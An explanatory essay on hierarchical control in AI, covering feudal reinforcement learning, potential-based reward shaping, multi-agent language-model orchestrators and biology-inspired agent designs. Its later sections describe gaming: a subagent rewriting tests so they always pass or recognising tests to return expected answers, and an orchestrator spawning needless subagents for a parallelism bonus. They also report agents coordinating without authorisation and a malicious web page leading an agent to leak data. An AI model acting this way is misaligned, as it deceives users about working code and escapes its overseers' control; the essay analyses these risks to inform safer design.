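Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each area. A manager could order a sub-manager to move north, south, east or west into the next area, or to search the current one. At first an order such as "east" meant nothing to a sub-manager, which had to learn from its rewards which moves satisfied the order.

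Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary Q-learning, which has no managers and estimates how good each action is in each position. The feudal system started more slowly, because its lower levels wasted many moves before they could carry out orders, but it then learned to reach the goal much faster. It also learned much faster after they moved the goal, since the lower levels could already travel efficiently between areas, including by routes that the first goal had never required. They made little effort to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

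The maze system is a working example of Levin's claim that neither level needs information about the other's goals or details. But this lack of information can lead to worse moves. At one square, the agent tended to go north when south would have been better, because of how the maze was divided into areas. A sub-manager with information about the larger goal could sometimes have bypassed its manager. But if every sub-manager had that information, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze.

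Reward hiding also trains sub-managers to reach targets that their managers chose by mistake. In the maze this is mostly an advantage, because a sub-manager that learns to go east on command has a useful skill even if the goal turns out to be in the west. But reward hiding depends on managers being able to check results. This is easy when the task is to enter the eastern area, and much harder when the task is to write a good report.

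### Rewards that ease the path and rewards that change the goal

A learner may take a very long time to find a distant reward by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

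Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. In their setting, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward n steps away is worth γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, the learner then receives a bonus of

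F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner starts. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. If γ is 1, this still holds as long as every policy eventually reaches a final state.

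Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, gives a small case. A bicycle stands at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move along the row costs 1, and the move into the goal pays 100. There is no discounting. One designer adds 3 for every step forward along the row. Another uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, which adds 3 for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. The totals are:

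| Route | Original reward | Bonus for forward steps only | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps forward and back, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the forward-only bonus, each trip forward and back adds 1 to the total reward, so the bicycle gets the most reward by delaying its arrival as long as possible. The designer added the bonus to make the goal easier to reach, but it changed the goal. With the potentials, each trip forward and back subtracts 2, as it did originally.

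The bonus from potentials works much like a hint. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as one without it that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. A bad potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. A good one approximates how much reward is still to come. For a grid where attempted moves succeeded 80 percent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, Ng and colleagues estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential.

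They also proved that any other kind of addition can change the optimal policy in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. In Klassen's case, if the forward bonus is b, a step forward and back earns b − 2, so any bonus below 2 leaves the goal unchanged. But to use a forward bonus safely, the designer has to know the penalty for each step, whereas a bonus from potentials is safe at any size. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

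The theorem applies to the best policy, which a limited learner may not find. Suppose the bicycle considers only its next reward. Without a bonus, a step either way from the middle of the row gives a reward of -1, so neither direction looks better. With the potentials, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -4, so the bicycle goes forward. If the designer had put the potentials in the wrong order, it would go back. The local slope determines where such a short-sighted part ends up, as it does for the units in the two-valley model. A far-sighted part would go to the goal even with the potentials in the wrong order.

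The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained network's own objective will match the reward, which is the concern behind mesa-optimisation.

### Orchestrators that steer by written instructions

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task and assigns the pieces to other AI agents. When these agents are language models, the orchestrator can steer them with written instructions, without training them with rewards.

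Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, which search for information in parallel and report back. On the company's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 working alone. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

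At first, the lead agent gave its subagents short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Other early systems created 50 subagents for simple questions, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It also gave the lead agent rules about effort: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents for a comparison, and more than 10 subagents only for complex research.

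These subagents were competent but couldn't correct the duplication because they couldn't detect it. They couldn't coordinate with one another, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them until they finished. However, when a tool failed and the system informed the agent, letting the agent adapt worked "surprisingly well". So the subagents could work around a fault they could observe, but not one that was visible only at the level of the whole system. The better instructions gave each subagent the information it couldn't find out for itself, without specifying its searches.

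The 90.2 percent gain reflects greater use of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as well as coordination. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed much of the gap.

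### When do added agents help?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025, later revised) compared single agents with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Every system had the same tools and the same total amount of computation, so each agent in a group could use less than an agent working alone. The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change from using a group instead. In the independent groups, a final step joined the agents' answers without comparing them.

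| Task | Single agent | Group with an orchestrator | Independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Adding agents lowered performance by 0.3 percent on average across all the tasks and kinds of group. The large gain in finance came from work that divides easily. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft doesn't divide this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. When a group did the task, the orchestrator assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that all of them could already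 see, and a third to the crafting. The group used much of its budget on messages.

Groups with an orchestrator did better than independent groups on five of the six tasks. This is some evidence that steering helps, but the independent groups are a weak comparison because nobody checked their answers. An orchestrator that gave poor instructions but caught mistakes at the end could still have beaten them.

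Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. Their results fit this rule only loosely. Single agents were well below 45 percent on web browsing and command-line tasks, yet adding an orchestrator brought no real gain on either. On office work, where single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time, groups whose members debated as equals did 5.6 percent better. Whether extra agents help seems to depend more on how well the task divides than on how hard it is.

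The study's statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out cases, compared with 20 percent by chance. It was much worse at predicting scores, explaining about 37 percent of their variation. A simpler version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 percent, so measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little.

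Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups but only 4.4 under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' text, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The estimates also didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for the other measurements.

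The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Better models may coordinate better, but a group of them also has less room to improve on tasks that one agent can already do.

### Training the orchestrator

Developers have since begun to train orchestrators to delegate. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) creates each subagent when needed, choosing its instructions, background information, tools and model. Training can improve all these choices, and the objective weighs performance against cost. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator, not the agents that carry out the work. The orchestrator's reward depends on success, cost, and whether its plans are complete and feasible.

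*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a larger system, Kimi K2.5, from the company Moonshot AI. Its trained orchestrator can create up to 100 subagents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. Its reward is

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

where r_perf is for performance, r_parallel is for working in parallel, r_finish is for finishing, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Moonshot AI hasn't published the full method, so other researchers can't easily reproduce it.

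A reward for parallel work could change the orchestrator's goal, just as the forward-only bonus did for the bicycle. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each subagent adds 0.02. The orchestrator then earns 1.02 for answering a simple question with one subagent, but 2 for giving the same answer with 50. Moonshot AI reports that it changed both weights gradually during training. If the weight on such a bonus falls to zero, extra subagents earn nothing, and further training can remove the habit of creating them. The bonus can then guide training temporarily, but unlike a potential-based bonus, it is safe only if training continues for long enough after it is gone. Designers should keep a penalty for cost, because they do want cheaper answers.

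Another weakness of training only the orchestrator is that it can earn full reward for vague instructions if the frozen agents are good at guessing the intended meaning. Similarly, competent cells can compensate for faulty genes and so hide them from selection. Developers could check for vague instructions by replacing the agents with weaker ones and seeing whether performance falls by more than the weaker agents' own limits would explain.

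*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a way for subagents to pass information up to the orchestrator while they work. A subagent runs until it finishes or finds that its working set-up needs to change. It then returns control to the orchestrator, which can adjust the set-up before the subagent continues. This addresses one problem in Anthropic's system, where the lead agent had to wait for its subagents to finish. But it relies on the subagent noticing that something is wrong, so it wouldn't have helped the two subagents that unknowingly did the same research.

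### Designs borrowed from biology

Several recent proposals take living things as a model for systems of AI agents. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, recommend five principles:

- autonomy at several scales
- growth by the self-assembly of active parts
- continual rebuilding of abilities
- use of physical and bodily constraints
- signalling throughout the system, which lets parts organise themselves and lets goals guide them from above

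The paper's examples of flexible problem-solving are biological: tadpoles with eyes on their tails, flatworms in barium and newts with oversized cells. They don't show that the same principles would improve an AI system. Some are also weaker biological evidence than they appear. For example, most of the tadpoles with tail eyes didn't learn the visual task. The paper also discloses that a company seeking to develop AI inspired by biology sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.

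*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) makes a more specific comparison. It describes the inputs and outputs of genes and software agents in the same mathematical terms, then compares the networks they form. In one pattern, the coherent feed-forward loop, a gene responds only when it receives a signal by two routes. The software version acts only if two separate checks approve. If each check misses 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of errors get past both. But two checks by the same language model will often miss the same errors. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent of errors get past both. Banu's proof allows for such correlation, and its conclusion would hold for any pair of checks, whether or not genes do anything similar.

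Banu also proves theorems about when groups of agents amplify errors or slow down, and reports that the theorems agree in general direction with published benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the benchmark results already existed. His software passes 1,813 tests, which show that it does what he intended but not that agents work better with it. His own benchmarks are more useful. He reports that agents' skills mostly didn't interfere with one another when he combined them, with one exception.

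Bennett distinguishes distributing work from delegating control. A company can spread a calculation over many chips without giving any chip a decision to make. Similarly, an orchestrator that sends ten subagents the same fixed script distributes work without delegating control. Based on his Law of the Stack, Bennett recommends imposing the weakest constraints that still produce the desired behaviour. He supports this with examples such as a drone swarm that survives the loss of any member because it has no leader, but he calls these thought experiments, not empirical proof.

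In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues use organisms, firms and markets to argue for systems of agents with deliberately narrow abilities and limited permissions, whose work other agents could check. They say the orchestrator needs limits too, because an orchestrator with every ability and full access would be the single powerful system they want to avoid. They acknowledge that limited agents offer less general ability for the same computing power, and that groups of agents can collude.

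These proposals contain sensible engineering advice, but the tested results come mostly from other work. Kim and colleagues' experiment, which did not draw on cell biology, is better evidence about when to divide a task than any of the biological comparisons. Researchers could use the same method to test those comparisons by running the same tasks on the same budget, with and without a feature such as local signalling between subagents.

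### Should an orchestrator leave the means to its subagents?

People often advise giving a part its goal and letting it choose the means, which fits Levin's account of bodies. The case for this is strong when nobody can foresee the right steps. Anthropic points out that research can't follow a fixed path, because each discovery changes what to look for next. A subagent also works more directly with the details than its orchestrator does, so it can respond sooner when something goes wrong.

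But the advice assumes that the part corrects its errors towards the intended end. Suppose a user wants software that works, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to make as many of the ten tests pass as it can. Each test checks for a different fault. The subagent might take any of three routes:

| Route | Tests passed | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the simple faults | 6 | 6 |
| Repair the difficult faults as well | 9 | 9 |
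| Rewrite the tests so that they always pass | 10 | 0 |

A subagent that can find only the first route repairs 6 faults, and a more capable one repairs 9. A subagent that finds all three routes and whose only objective is to satisfy its instructions repairs none. More ability helps until the subagent can reach the wrong result by a route that the orchestrator didn't consider.

A fixed list of simple repairs would avoid this, but the subagent would then repair at most 6 faults, and it might repair none if a tool failed halfway through. Forbidding changes to the tests returns the subagent to the second route, unless it finds another trick, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. As with Powers's control loops, correcting the objective is more reliable than blocking routes one by one, at least when the orchestrator can describe what the user wants.

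Anthropic met a mild version of this problem. Human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. The agents were good at finding pages that appeared relevant, which wasn't quite what users needed. Anthropic added guidance on source quality, which helped resolve the problem. A list of approved searches might also have worked, but it would have removed the flexibility that made the agents useful. Communication between subagents can add to the danger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated with one another without authorisation.

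Telling a subagent why it has a task can also help. Bennett cites mission command, a military practice in which the units closest to the situation may depart from detailed orders to serve their commander's broader intent, which they can do only because they know it. Feudal reinforcement learning hides the larger purpose from the lower levels, and cells presumably have no use for it, but a language model can read an explanation. If the subagent that studied the chip crisis of 2021 had known that the user was asking about current supplies, it could have corrected the misunderstanding itself. But a subagent may also misread the larger purpose and set aside a correct instruction.

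Objectives will sometimes be wrong in ways that nobody notices, so limits on what subagents can do remain useful even when the orchestrator lets them choose their own steps. The best limits work whatever route a subagent finds. Hyland and colleagues advise against giving one agent private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted external communication all at once, because instructions on a malicious page could then lead it to send the data out. Without external communication, the agent can't send the data anywhere. This is compatible with Bennett's advice to use the weakest sufficient constraints, but which constraints are sufficient depends on the subagent. A limit that was enough for one model may fail with a more capable one, so developers need to test their limits again with each new model.
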